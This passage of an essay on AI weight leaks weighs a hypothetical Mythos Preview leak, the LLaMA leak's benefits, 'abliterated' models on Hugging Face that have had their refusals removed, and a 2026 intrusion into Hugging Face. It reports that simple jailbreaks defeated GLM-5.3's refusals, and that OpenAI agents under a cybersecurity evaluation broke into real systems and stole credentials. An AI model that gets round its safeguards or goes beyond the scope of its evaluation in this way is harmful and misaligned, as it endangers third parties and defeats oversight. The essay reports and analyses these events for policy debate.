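A leak of Mythos Preview's weights would have been very different. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's approved partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. If the Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 had obtained its weights and posted them on 21 April, the day Bloomberg reported the breach, attackers could have searched the same software at the same time, without the filters or monitoring.

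How long that advantage would have lasted depends on when open-weight models caught up. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, treat GLM-5.3 as the first comparable one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, which would put the advantage at nearly five months. But if Epoch's lag of 6 to 7 months runs from GLM-5.3's release, that model matched only closed models that predate Mythos Preview. In that case, open-weight models didn't catch up until a later model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the advantage would have been closer to seven months.

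Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as both capable and badly protected. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports the claim about capability. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A leaked Mythos would not have stayed harder to misuse than GLM-5.3 for long, because anyone holding the weights could have fine-tuned the refusals away.

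A few months matter in security because people remain exposed to a known flaw until the software's maker has fixed it and they have installed the update. Epoch AI reports an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 read fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. By autumn, attackers could try this with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released for free, but attackers with a leaked Mythos could have tried it in spring, when defenders were less prepared.

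### What people gained from the LLaMA leak

The best-known benefit is software for running language models at home. Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp on 10 March 2023, about a week after the torrent appeared. It ran LLaMA on an ordinary processor, so people no longer needed an expensive graphics card. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio build on llama.cpp and let people without programming skills run models on their own computers.

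Gerganov could have written llama.cpp without the leak. The program contains no weights, and it builds on a mathematics library that predates LLaMA. He had started the library in September 2022 and had already used it to run Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The leak gave a model worth running to many people who could not have got one under licence, and they tested the software on all sorts of machines. Without the leak, approved researchers could still have used llama.cpp, but far fewer people would have reported faults and suggested improvements.

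Most of the early academic work did not need the leak either. Alpaca, Vicuna and the 2023 adversarial strings all came from university researchers, who could apply to Meta for access to LLaMA.

Hobbyists, independent researchers without an institution, and businesses that wanted to experiment did need the leak, although none of them had permission to use the model. It gave them access four and a half months before Llama 2 made access legal. This assumes that Meta would have published Llama 2 anyway. If the leak pushed Meta to publish it, much of what followed, good and bad, resulted from the leak.

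Supporters of open models point to larger benefits for safety research and competition, which the senators conceded in their letter. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. Nearly all of these benefits come from models whose developers meant to publish the weights.

### Altered models on Hugging Face

By late 2026 anyone could download a model whose safeguards someone else had already removed. The most popular method, abliteration, finds the internal signal that leads a model to refuse and changes the weights to suppress it. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 such models in spring 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

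*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July more than 6,500 models had tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Heretic is a free program that removes a model's refusals automatically. This count measures supply more than use, since one altered model can appear in many sizes and file formats, and some may have hardly any users.

Most of them are also published models rather than leaked ones. The examples Stokel-Walker gives are versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek 4.1, whose developers chose to release the weights, so tighter security at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have kept them off the platform.

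Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model whose refusals have been removed was not necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". The same uploader's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A version from a different group also stayed up. That group describes it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and says it has produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

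People who know the technique disagree about how much this matters. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls an abliterated model an "answering machine" and considers safety training a form of censorship. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the groundwork for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker of feeling torn. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and offering finished copies to everyone. In Woodward's view, the altered copies add little for a skilled attacker and more for someone who could not have made one.

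Enforcement has been just as patchy for sexual images. In 2025, after the platform Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users who had downloaded the models before the deadline organised to preserve them by uploading more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that the company had removed some deepfake tools after press reports but still hosted many others. A month later, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* reported that the part of the site where people run such tools in a browser had almost no safeguards.

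None of these three investigations traces the tools to leaked weights. Some image models may derive in small part from the model that leaked from NovelAI in 2022, but openly released models have been good enough for this purpose since Stable Diffusion came out.

### Defenders with their own copies

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, took credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's security staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted AI to help them read it.

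Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

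Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted service, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but those teams would still have to send their logs to another company. The case supports publishing some weights but not leaking them, since GLM-5.2 was free to download.

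At the time, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. METR's investigation in August found that the intruders were OpenAI agents that had broken in during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR estimated that about 700 agents had taken part. It could examine their behaviour and reasoning because the agents had run on systems OpenAI controlled.
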